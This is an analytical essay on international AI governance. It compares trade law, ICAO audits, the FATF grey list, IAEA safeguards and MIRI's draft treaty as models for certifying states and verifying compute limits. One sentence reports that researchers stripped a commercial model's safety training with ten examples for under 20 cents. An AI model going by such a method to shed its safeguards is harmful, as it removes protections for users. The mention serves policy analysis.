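Russia's foreign ministry has published WAICO's founding agreement, which settles several points that the Chinese government's summary left open. According to Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, any state can join and each member has one vote in the council. The council seeks consensus but can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 founding members ratified and voted, 26 of them could therefore adopt a standard. If WAICO qualified as an international body, that standard could become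 the required starting point for product rules in more than 160 WTO members, including the United States and the EU, neither of which has a vote in WAICO.

This is some way off. WAICO has published no standards, and the Appellate Body also considers whether other governments recognise a body's work in standardisation. A future tribunal might give the consensus principle more weight than it received in the sardine ruling. Membership could also be a problem, because the test requires a body to be open to all WTO members. These include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips and which China does not accept as a state. However, Taiwan is also outside ISO, and ISO has kept its standing.

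UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reported that China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026. After the tuna case, however, WAICO's standing depends on whether a country can join without an invitation. Sytnik also points out that the agreement creates no permanent independent body of technical experts and does not limit how much money one donor can give. Those gaps would make WAICO's impartiality harder to prove.

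### Models sold as a service

The agreement on technical barriers covers products but not services. A surgical robot with AI inside it is plainly a product. A chatbot that customers reach over the internet is most likely a service, which would put it under a different WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services. That treaty's duty on standards is much weaker. A tribunal reviewing a country's technical rules for a service takes account of international standards only where that country already applies them. Downloaded model weights are harder to classify, and governments have argued since the 1990s over whether downloaded software is a good or a service.

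The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade in 2021, so it evidently considered at least part of the Act to be product regulation. But companies sell most frontier AI over the internet, so trade law applies least to the models that most worry governments.

Article 2.4 also applies only once a government decides to regulate, so a country with no AI safety rules complies with it. Trade law can make existing regulations more alike, but it cannot make a reluctant government adopt any.

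### Notices and audits in aviation

Aviation has a more direct way of handling reluctant governments. ICAO, a UN agency with 193 member states, works under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of members object. Article 38 of the convention allows a state to depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO immediately. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules has 60 days to give notice. ICAO then informs every other member.

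A notice that a country departs from an ICAO standard has consequences under another article, which says that states have to recognise each other's pilot licences and certificates of airworthiness only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. China has written this condition into its aviation law. A government can depart from the minimum standards, but other governments can then refuse its pilots and aircraft.

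Huang, in Völkerrechtsblog, gives Article 38 too much credit in attributing the near-universal adoption of ICAO's standards to the "peer visibility" it creates. Many governments filed the required notices late or never, and a government that does not know how badly its inspectors perform cannot report it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost patience and began its own assessments of foreign authorities in 1992. ICAO made safety audits compulsory for all its members in 1999.

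ICAO's auditors examine the state's ability to supervise aviation, while the state itself checks individual airlines. The auditors ask questions in eight areas, from legislation and licensing to accident investigation, and the state's score is the share it answers satisfactorily. After two decades of audits, the world average in the early 2020s was a little under 70%. If the auditors find a serious danger, ICAO issues a public warning called a significant safety concern.

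The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) issued Thailand a safety warning in 2015, after auditors found that the country had not properly vetted its airlines. ICAO did not ground any airlines, but Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand reorganised its regulator and recertified its international airlines. ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025.

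States also get help fixing the problems that audits find. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff, according to Trager and colleagues. Trager and colleagues also note that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Jet engines, radar and better training probably account for most of that improvement, and ICAO's share is hard to isolate.

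An AI version of Article 38 would be easy to draft. Each government would register where its rules for testing models or reporting incidents fall below a common standard. Even an American administration that rejects international supervision might accept this, because no foreign official could overrule a registered difference. But governments do not have to recognise each other's approvals of AI models, so they would have no recognition to withdraw from a country with poor rules, and the notices would inform people but put little pressure on governments.

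### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, has put strong pressure on countries despite having hardly any legal power. It has 40 members and no treaty, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations.

In an evaluation, experts from other countries review a country's laws and then spend about two weeks there interviewing officials and bankers. They rate its compliance with each recommendation. They also rate its results on 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict launderers, because a country can pass excellent laws and never use them. The FATF's members then discuss and adopt the experts' report. A country with poor ratings usually has a year to improve. If it does too little, the members agree an action plan with its government and put the country on a public list of "jurisdictions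 under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. To get off the list, it has to complete the plan and pass another visit. The FATF calls for much harsher treatment of the few countries on a separate black list, including North Korea and Iran.

Banks impose most of the penalty for being grey-listed. Regulators can fine them heavily for handling dirty money, so they ask more questions about payments from a listed country, charge more for them, or drop the customers. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, studied 89 emerging and developing economies and estimated that listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of national income. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, found a smaller effect in bank messaging data. The number of payments that listed countries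 received fell by up to 10%, but the number they sent did not change, and there was little sign of damage to trade. Such estimates are uncertain because countries are often already in trouble when they are listed. The true cost is probably above zero, though, since governments work hard to get off the list.

The pressure changes laws. The share of countries complying with the recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, according to FATF figures that Trager and colleagues cite. It is unclear whether money laundering has fallen, because nobody can measure it well, and the FATF itself found that enforcement lagged behind legislation.

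Members of the Financial Action Task Force can be put on its grey list, as Iceland, Turkey and South Africa have been. The United States has never been listed, although its 2016 evaluation rated it non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies. Under the rules, one bad rating does not trigger a listing, so this does not prove favouritism. But many of the countries on the list had no seat when the members wrote those rules.

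An AI grey list would need someone to enforce it, as banks do for the financial grey list. A hospital that buys software from a country with weak AI rules faces no fine and may welcome the lower price. A listing would mostly bring a country bad publicity unless governments made buyers liable or blocked imports.

### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose that states set up an International AI Organization (IAIO) to write minimum standards and certify each state's system for regulating AI. The IAIO would examine whether a state had adopted the standards in law, whether it could enforce them, and whether the results were adequate, much as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does for rules against money laundering. Participating states would then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states.

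The standards might require each state to license three things:

- the development and release of any model trained with more than about 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk
- companies that train models with more than a set amount of compute
- data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, which would have to account for their chips and refuse to serve unlicensed developers

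The penalty for losing certification is loss of trade. Participating states would ban imports of AI from uncertified jurisdictions and of goods whose supply chains use such AI. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those jurisdictions. In the stronger version of the plan, a state must write these bans into its own law to be certified. This requirement is clever because sanctions usually fail when each government hopes that others will bear the cost. Here the bans apply automatically, and governments would have to organise to avoid them.

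Certifying states also protects commercial secrets. Foreign inspectors might leak a frontier laboratory's training methods, so the plan leaves inspection to the home regulator, which acts as a "firewall". The drawback is that the IAIO learns about a laboratory mainly through an official whose reports may be biased by pride in the laboratory or fear of it.

The paper urged governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. They have held several summits since, but no government has set out to create the organisation.

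### A state loses its certificate

Tarvia is a hypothetical certified state with one frontier developer and exports worth $20 billion a year. Participating states buy $14 billion of those exports, including $2 billion in AI services, $3 billion in machines with a Tarvian model inside, and $9 billion in everything else, from furniture to car parts.

IAIO auditors visit and find that Tarvia's regulator licensed a large model without seeing any test results. The regulator, which employs three engineers, also failed to notice that a data centre with 8,000 chips had rented computing time to an unlicensed firm. Trager and colleagues don't specify a procedure for withdrawing a certificate, but it could follow the FATF's. The auditors report to the IAIO's governing board, whose members include technical experts, civil society, and states with and without frontier developers. The board gives Tarvia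 a year to fix the problems. Tarvia passes a new law but hires nobody, and the board withdraws the certificate.

Customs officers and licensing offices in the participating states block shipments under their own laws; the IAIO cannot do so itself. If these states ban only AI services and machines that contain a Tarvian model, Tarvia loses $5 billion in sales, a quarter of its exports. If the makers of half the other goods used Tarvian AI to design them or to run their factories, a ban on everything made using Tarvian AI anywhere in its supply chain covers another $4.5 billion, bringing the loss to almost half of all exports. Tarvia's data centres also stop receiving new chips.

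To recover, Tarvia has to test the licensed model properly, penalise the data centre, and show that its regulator can catch the next violation. It could hire engineers, which would take time. It could also ask the IAIO to monitor Tarvian firms, a service the plan offers to states that lack the means to do it themselves. Tarvian authorities would still impose any penalties. The auditors then return, and the board votes again.

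Some of the voting governments will have domestic developers that picked up Tarvia's customers in the meantime, and they gain from each month of delay. A fair procedure would set a deadline for the second audit and give Tarvia a body to appeal to.

### The bans under trade law

Tarvia might first appeal to the WTO, where Trager and colleagues expect the bans to survive. Trade treaties let governments restrict imports when necessary to protect life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A tribunal would weigh the importance of the goal, how much the ban contributes to that goal and restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues consider the goal important enough and think the bans would probably pass if they were effective and matched an agreed international standard. As a further defence, they cite the clauses that let states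 protect their essential security interests.

A closer precedent is *US – Shrimp*. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, which was in effect jurisdictional certification. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the goal but rejected how the United States had pursued it. American officials had demanded essentially the same programme as their own, negotiated seriously with only some of the exporting countries, and turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets just because it came from an uncertified country. The United States then agreed to accept different programmes that worked about as well, and in 2001 the Appellate Body ruled in its favour.

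The IAIO's design does well on the first two points, since it lets states choose their own regulatory methods and invites all of them to take part. It does badly on the third because a Tarvian company with a thoroughly tested model would lose its foreign customers over its government's failings. Tarvia could argue that testing the model itself would be a milder measure. An exception for products that pass an independent test would help, though it would also reduce the pressure on Tarvia's government.

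The organisation's membership matters too. The paper suggests that a small group of states might start the regime and admit others later. Until the others could join, its standards would probably not count as international under the tuna ruling, and the bans would lose much of their legal protection.

### Tracing a model through a supply chain

The wider ban depends on customs officers knowing which goods embody which AI. Trager and colleagues compare this with tracking timber. The Forest Stewardship Council, a private certifier, has auditors follow wood from forest to shop, and only certified firms can handle it. Trager and colleagues add that digital files can be marked and tampering detected, and they suggest a registry that gives each AI chip a unique number. They concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

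The timber comparison makes the plan look easier to enforce than it is. A table contains the wood it was made from, but a car part may carry no trace of the model that helped an engineer design it. If a programmer at a small supplier asks a Tarvian chatbot to fix some code, no inspector can tell from the finished part, and the supplier may not know either. Models with open weights are even harder to trace, because anyone can download a copy, alter it and rename it.

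Customs could demand a signed declaration from each supplier and punish false ones, which would at least deter large firms. But honest exporters would bear most of the cost. Governments would do better to confine the ban to AI services, products that contain a model, and chips. That would still put a quarter of Tarvia's exports at risk, which is probably enough to persuade its government to hire engineers.

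### Powerful states and military AI

Tarvia is small, but regulators have also acted against larger countries. The FAA downgraded India's safety rating in 2014 and Mexico's in 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any for more than two years, and Mexico reformed its regulator. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but has turned down repeated Ukrainian requests to blacklist Russia, and nobody has tried anything comparable against the United States.

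If the IAIO suspended the United States, the other members would have to give up many of the best models and most of the best chips. They would more likely find a reason to renew its certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation. They suggest reserving board seats for the leading AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear ones, and note that all the great powers want to prevent catastrophes and to keep dangerous capabilities from smaller actors. They also admit that if a few key markets left, the stronger version of the plan might become the weaker one, in which each state decides for itself whether to impose bans.

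Events since 2023 have made a single certifier less likely. The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips and AI, and Kazakhstan has joined both it and the China-led WAICO. According to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that countries which also join the rival Chinese system could lose their place in the American one. Market access would then depend on a country's choice of ally, regardless of how good its regulator is. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* warns companies that one bloc may not accept an audit or certificate from the other.

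The plan also leaves out military AI. Trager and colleagues argue that arms control is slow and often fails, and that companies were doing most of the frontier work. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, while the federal government invested about $3 billion. They hope that civilian rules will become a minimum standard for armed forces, which buy much of their technology from civilian suppliers, and that methods of monitoring companies will later be useful for monitoring armies.

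The reasoning was sound in 2023, but the boundary is blurred. The paper defines it in one place by how people use a system, and in another by whether the system was built under the state's direct authority for purposes such as defence. A commercial model that an army rents falls on different sides of the boundary under the two definitions. This is now ordinary, since in 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The second definition is better for safety because it keeps a company's training runs under licence whoever its customers are. But it also lets a government that dislikes the licensing rules avoid them by moving the training run into a defence programme.

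## How compliance could be checked: the IAEA model

Under the certification plan, an international body would learn about a laboratory mainly from the laboratory's own government. The IAEA sends its own inspectors, so AI proposals often use it as a model for verification, which means gathering evidence on whether a state or company keeps an agreed obligation. The agency's methods work well for some purposes, but its record also includes serious failures, some of which no inspector could have prevented.

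### Help in return for inspections

The IAEA's main aim under its statute is to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy, according to a U.S. Department of Energy guide to the agency's work. States without nuclear weapons can get help with reactors, cancer treatment and training. In return, they accept safeguards, the agency's system of declarations, measurements and inspections for nuclear material. Since 1970, the non-proliferation treaty has made safeguards compulsory for its members without nuclear weapons. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, explain that each of these states must conclude an agreement with the agency covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

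The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers face much lighter inspection. Each offers a list of facilities, and the agency picks some of them to inspect. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency's conclusion about these five states covered only material in the selected facilities, and allowed that a state might have withdrawn some of it. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular items.

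Every other state first declares its nuclear facilities and how much material each one holds, and inspectors then check these accounts against their own measurements. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 290 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If inspectors find 507 kg, either 3 kg is missing or a measurement was wrong.

The IAEA judges whether such a gap matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which uranium-235 makes up at least 20%. The missing 3 kg is less than half a significant quantity. But a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and measures it to within 1%, could lose 80 kg without an obvious gap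 in its books. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install cameras and take samples.

How often inspectors need to check depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb components. The agency estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The agency's budget partly determines the quantities it uses. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA used that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of funds.

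Every year the agency's secretariat evaluates what it knows about each state and reports its conclusions. If it finds a violation, the Director General takes the matter to the Board of Governors. The Board can declare the state in non-compliance by a majority vote, tell it to correct the violation and cut off the agency's assistance. The Board must also report the state to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force.

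### Where detection failed

Iraq had a full safeguards agreement in the 1980s, and inspectors who visited twice a year found its declared material in order. Their accounting was sound, but it covered only what Iraq chose to declare. Iraq was also working on a bomb, partly at the same nuclear centre, in buildings the inspectors did not enter. The IAEA learned how far the programme had got only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

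The agency responded in 1993 with a reform programme. It could introduce some of the changes under its existing powers but needed states' consent for others. In May 1997 the Board approved a model text for obtaining that consent, the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research and equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. The Arms Control Association describes the result as a shift from counting known material to building a picture of the whole country.

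With the protocol in force, the agency can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first reached that conclusion in 1999. But states can refuse the protocol or stop applying it. According to Hiroshima for Peace, 134 states without nuclear weapons had ratified it by November 2022. Iran applied it provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021.

Inspectors also missed Iran's secret nuclear programme until an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount. An AI inspectorate that visited only the data centres on a government's list would be as easy to deceive as the IAEA was in Iraq, so it would need tips from outsiders and a right to follow them up.

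### Where enforcement failed

Inspectors quickly found a discrepancy in North Korea's account of its plutonium. In 1992 the country declared a small amount, which it said it had separated in a single operation. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested several operations, so the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused. In April 1993 the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* lists the case among the reasons for the Additional Protocol, but better access rights would not have changed the Council's response.

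The case of Iran has gone on much longer. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council told it to halt certain nuclear activities and then passed several rounds of sanctions. A 2015 deal between Iran and six powers suspended the sanctions in return for limits on the programme and closer inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran gradually stopped keeping to it, and the UN sanctions returned in 2025.

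On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions (AFP, *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'*, 2025). *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the Board's resolution, named three places where Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities. Much of the work was more than twenty years old, but the Board also objected that since 2019 Iran had cleaned up sites and given explanations that were not technically credible. The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council.

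Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. Iran and the agency signed an agreement in September 2025 on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled it ten weeks later after another critical Board resolution (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). A second war began in February 2026. In June the Board regretted that Iran had done nothing for a year to put matters right (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).

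The IAEA Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto new measures in the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

Iran's foreign ministry blames the American and Israeli attacks for the supposed non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). This is a plausible explanation of why inspectors cannot enter bombed buildings, but it does not explain the June 2025 finding, which concerned Iran's conduct before the bombing.

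The attacks also made much of the inspectors' knowledge out of date. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the June 2025 strikes, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, between ten and eleven significant quantities. By mid-November 2026 the agency had access only to the Bushehr power plant and could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency has also found no proof of diversion. Other governments may conclude that an honest declaration gives an enemy a list of targets.

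Better instruments might have detected Iraq's secret nuclear program earlier, but they would have made little difference in North Korea, where the IAEA had enough evidence and the Security Council did not act on it. An AI agency that reported to the Council would face the same vetoes, and two of the five countries with a veto are home to nearly all frontier developers.

### Uranium and chips compared

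Critics of an "IAEA for AI" usually start from the differences between the two technologies, and there are many.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Plutonium and enriched uranium, and the plants that produce them | Advanced chips, the factories that make them, large supplies of power, and a small number of experts |
| What inspectors can count | Kilograms, centrifuges, the mix of isotopes in a sample | Chips, electricity and, with the operator's help, computing operations |
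| What people can copy | Designs, but not the material | Code and model weights, almost for free |
| Who owns it | Governments and heavily regulated utilities | Mostly private companies, some of which rent their chips to others |
| How fast it changes | The IAEA has used the figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 since at least 1980 | Models, chips and training methods improve every few months |

Computing power for AI is scarce and concentrated, which supports the analogy with nuclear inspections. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. An inspectorate covering just those two countries could therefore monitor about nine tenths of the total, much of it in buildings that are easy to spot. Chips also seem easier to control than uranium in one respect, because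 they cannot be mined.

The IAEA analogy is weakest when it comes to copying. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the accounts eventually show the loss, but no inventory would reveal a stolen copy of a model's weights, because the original stays in place.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts on both sides accept. Its example is two Soviet missiles of the 1980s that looked the same from outside, though a treaty with the United States banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. There is no comparable measurement of whether an AI model will behave dangerously. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that an inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them, but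 needs abilities that match an AI system's to establish what that system can do. This is a good reason to expect more from an agency that counts chips than from one that certifies models as safe.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and finds that many do not depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. Some borrow a concept, and others look for policies that failed. Hatz also considers it useful to find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. That seems right, and it suggests borrowing parts of the IAEA's system without assuming that the rest would carry over.

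### What a compute threshold counts

The closest equivalent in AI to the IAEA's significant quantity is a compute threshold, a limit based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's frontier AI law of 2025, for example, set its threshold at 10^26 operations.

An H100, a widely used AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, can in theory do about 990 trillion operations a second. In practice a chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the maximum. The number of chips needed to reach the threshold in 100 days is then:

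- 10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 seconds of work for a single chip
- 100 days = 8.64×10^6 seconds
- 2.5×10^11 ÷ (8.64×10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

A developer with half as many chips needs 200 days, and one with chips twice as fast needs only half as many chips to finish in the same time. With cooling and other equipment, 29,000 H100s would use around 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. A company could hardly build such a site without its power supplier noticing, and satellites might well detect it too.

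But the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third of the previous year's level each year. After two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.1×10^25, well below the threshold. That would take about 3,200 chips running for 100 days. Several smaller training runs could also add up to a large one without crossing the threshold, unless the rule counted them together.

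A training threshold misses many dangerous steps because they involve hardly any training. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A thief who copies a finished model uses no training compute, and an owner can get more out of an existing model by running more copies of it or letting it work longer on each problem. A threshold can help inspectors find who is building the largest new models, but they then have to examine the models by other means.

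### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban the development of superintelligence and create an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce the ban. Its writers call it an illustration and say they are not experts in international law.

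The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's figure. At the speed assumed above, 290 chips would reach that limit in 100 days. A government would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before they started and hand over the training code, and the agency could order a pause if a model looked dangerous. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead. Runs below 10^22 operations would need no permission.

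The treaty would enforce this by tracking AI chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a site that the agency monitors. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and send the agency a register of them, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would also give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and the agency would monitor the factories that make new ones. Inspectors would check the sites for banned training runs through a mixture of on-site presence, cameras, power measurements and operators' declarations. Someone with a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need almost five years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations.

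MIRI's draft treaty also draws on lessons from Iraq. It would let the agency carry out up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, at undeclared sites. The agency could act on information from other governments' intelligence services or from whistleblowers, to whom members would have to offer asylum. The host government would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the agency calling for an inspection.

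A majority of a 15-member Executive Council would have to approve each challenge inspection. The Security Council's five permanent members would have seats but no veto, so the ten elected members could send inspectors to a site in Nevada or Xinjiang over the objections of all five. The lack of a veto makes this arrangement more neutral than the Security Council's, but it also makes the great powers unlikely to sign it.

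In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a fuller MIRI version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take a more realistic view of power. They replace the 15 seats with a council of the United States and China, which could later admit others. The two countries would also check on each other independently, with the agreement's support. They acknowledge that the plan would give up some useful AI and the American lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

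Other proposals are much more modest. Accascina, a former UN development official, argued in PassBlue in July 2026 that the UN discusses the effects of AI but has no presence where companies build it. He pointed out that after the White House lifted its suspension of Anthropic's most capable model, it let only about a hundred American institutions use the model. He thinks other countries should not have to depend on such decisions. He wants a small UN unit, built from existing UN assets such as its computing centre, to test models before release. Laboratories would give it the same voluntary access they give the British and American institutes.

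Accascina's unit could start without a treaty, and he thinks companies would welcome a certificate that was respected outside Washington and London. That may be true of companies that sell worldwide. But the unit would have no right to enter a laboratory, and a company that disliked its findings could end the arrangement. The unit would be closer to a testing service than to the IAEA, and so would the first stages of the institution Norway and Finland have proposed.

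### Secrecy

Any inspection reveals some information to the inspectors, and governments have rejected verification for this reason before. The United States rejected a plan to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it feared for companies' trade secrets. Wasil and colleagues also describe the convention's greatest failure, when the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons and the world learned of it from defectors. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to allow more openness about AI only if those governments think the danger is serious.

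Designers can reduce the problem by checking as little as possible. An inspector enforcing a ban on large training runs needs to know whether a group of chips is training a new model or running an old one, but doesn't need to read what users ask it. Similarly, the neutron measurements on Soviet missiles gave inspectors the answer to one question without revealing the warhead's design. MIRI's draft treaty would also let the inspected government approve the members of a challenge team.

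This reply works better for some of the treaty's rules than for others. The treaty requires the full training code for medium-sized runs, which is among the most sensitive information a company has. Nobody has yet shown that rival governments would trust a device that reports what their chips are doing. Until someone does, the treaty relies on inspectors with constant physical access, and few armed forces would let inspectors into their data centres.

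### Diffusion and better methods

Chips and models have already spread beyond the largest clusters. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months, according to Gomes. At the price MIRI uses, about $31,000 per chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in under six days. Models are even harder to contain. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million that anyone could download. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with open weights, took about 4×10^24 operations to train, so MIRI's treaty would forbid anyone to train it today but could not recall existing copies.

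MIRI would answer that smuggling has been easy because no one keeps an international register of chips. A handful of factories make the advanced ones, so inspectors could follow new chips from the production line. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Baker, who argues that preparation would reduce the problems of verification to a level that nuclear arms control has managed. The paper also warns that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has gaps. For chips already sold, Scher and colleagues rely on purchase records, power use and intelligence agencies, but a government could probably keep a few hundred undetected.

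Gomes, by contrast, would allow open models and build safeguards into the chips that run them, under a multilateral body with a role like the IAEA's. He argues that restricting open models pushes people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers, and hurts poorer countries that cannot train their own models. His approach would suit many governments better than a ban, although old chips without safeguards would stay in use for years.

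Better training methods are a harder problem for MIRI's draft treaty than smuggling, because they make every hidden chip more useful. The draft lets the agency's head lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council has to approve the change. It also restricts research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train. The agency would interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations and track where certain experts worked. The draft cites an estimate by David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant budget to develop a frontier model.

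The research ban seems the part of MIRI's scheme least likely to survive a negotiation. A list of 150 people is manageable, but ideas are harder to check than chips, and the IAEA does not forbid physicists to publish. The monitoring would fall on people who had done nothing wrong. It may also miss much of the research if AI systems come to do it, a prospect that Scher and colleagues treat as a reason to hurry. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how such a ban could be checked and leaves open where its boundaries should lie.

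### Whether the great powers would accept inspectors

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have owned dangerous nuclear facilities and raw materials. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw the proposal as a way to make American dominance permanent. The same study argues that the non-proliferation treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. China could see a freeze on AI the same way the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, while the United States fears losing its lead.

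Accascina replies that an atomic agency looked just as unlikely in 1953, and the superpowers' later cooperation on the IAEA is encouraging. But the agency they built mostly inspects other countries and has never had the right to enter the superpowers' own weapons plants. A similar system for AI would leave out the laboratories that matter most.

The treaties that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals are a better precedent for that part of the task. Under the first START treaty, in force from 1994, each side could inspect the other's sites at short notice and station its own monitors around the clock at certain facilities to check every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. A joint commission settled questions by consensus, and neither government had to trust an international official. Scher and colleagues' council of two resembles this arrangement more than the IAEA.

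Such an arrangement lasts only as long as both sides want it. Russia stopped American inspections in August 2022 and suspended the last of these treaties the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States could still watch Russian missile silos from space, but without inspectors it would have a harder time monitoring what Chinese chips were computing.

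## How existing institutions settle disputes between states

The joint commission under the START treaty could settle a question only when Moscow and Washington agreed on the answer. Many other treaties provide for a third party to help the states talk, recommend a solution or decide the matter. The table lists these procedures from the one that leaves governments the most control to the one that leaves them the least.

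| Procedure | Who starts it | Who decides | What follows a refusal to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Either government | The parties | Nothing, unless a treaty lets the other side take the next step |
| Mediation | The parties together | The parties, with a mediator's help | The talks end, or a signed settlement is broken |
| Expert fact-finding | Usually the parties together | Experts on the facts, the parties on everything else | Embarrassment, and evidence for a later case |
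| Compliance committee | Another member, the secretariat or the state itself | The committee recommends and all the members decide | Help, a warning or the loss of treaty privileges |
| Arbitration | Both parties, or one if a treaty allows it | Arbitrators whom the parties help to choose | Depends on the treaty: trade retaliation at the WTO, almost nothing under the law of the sea |
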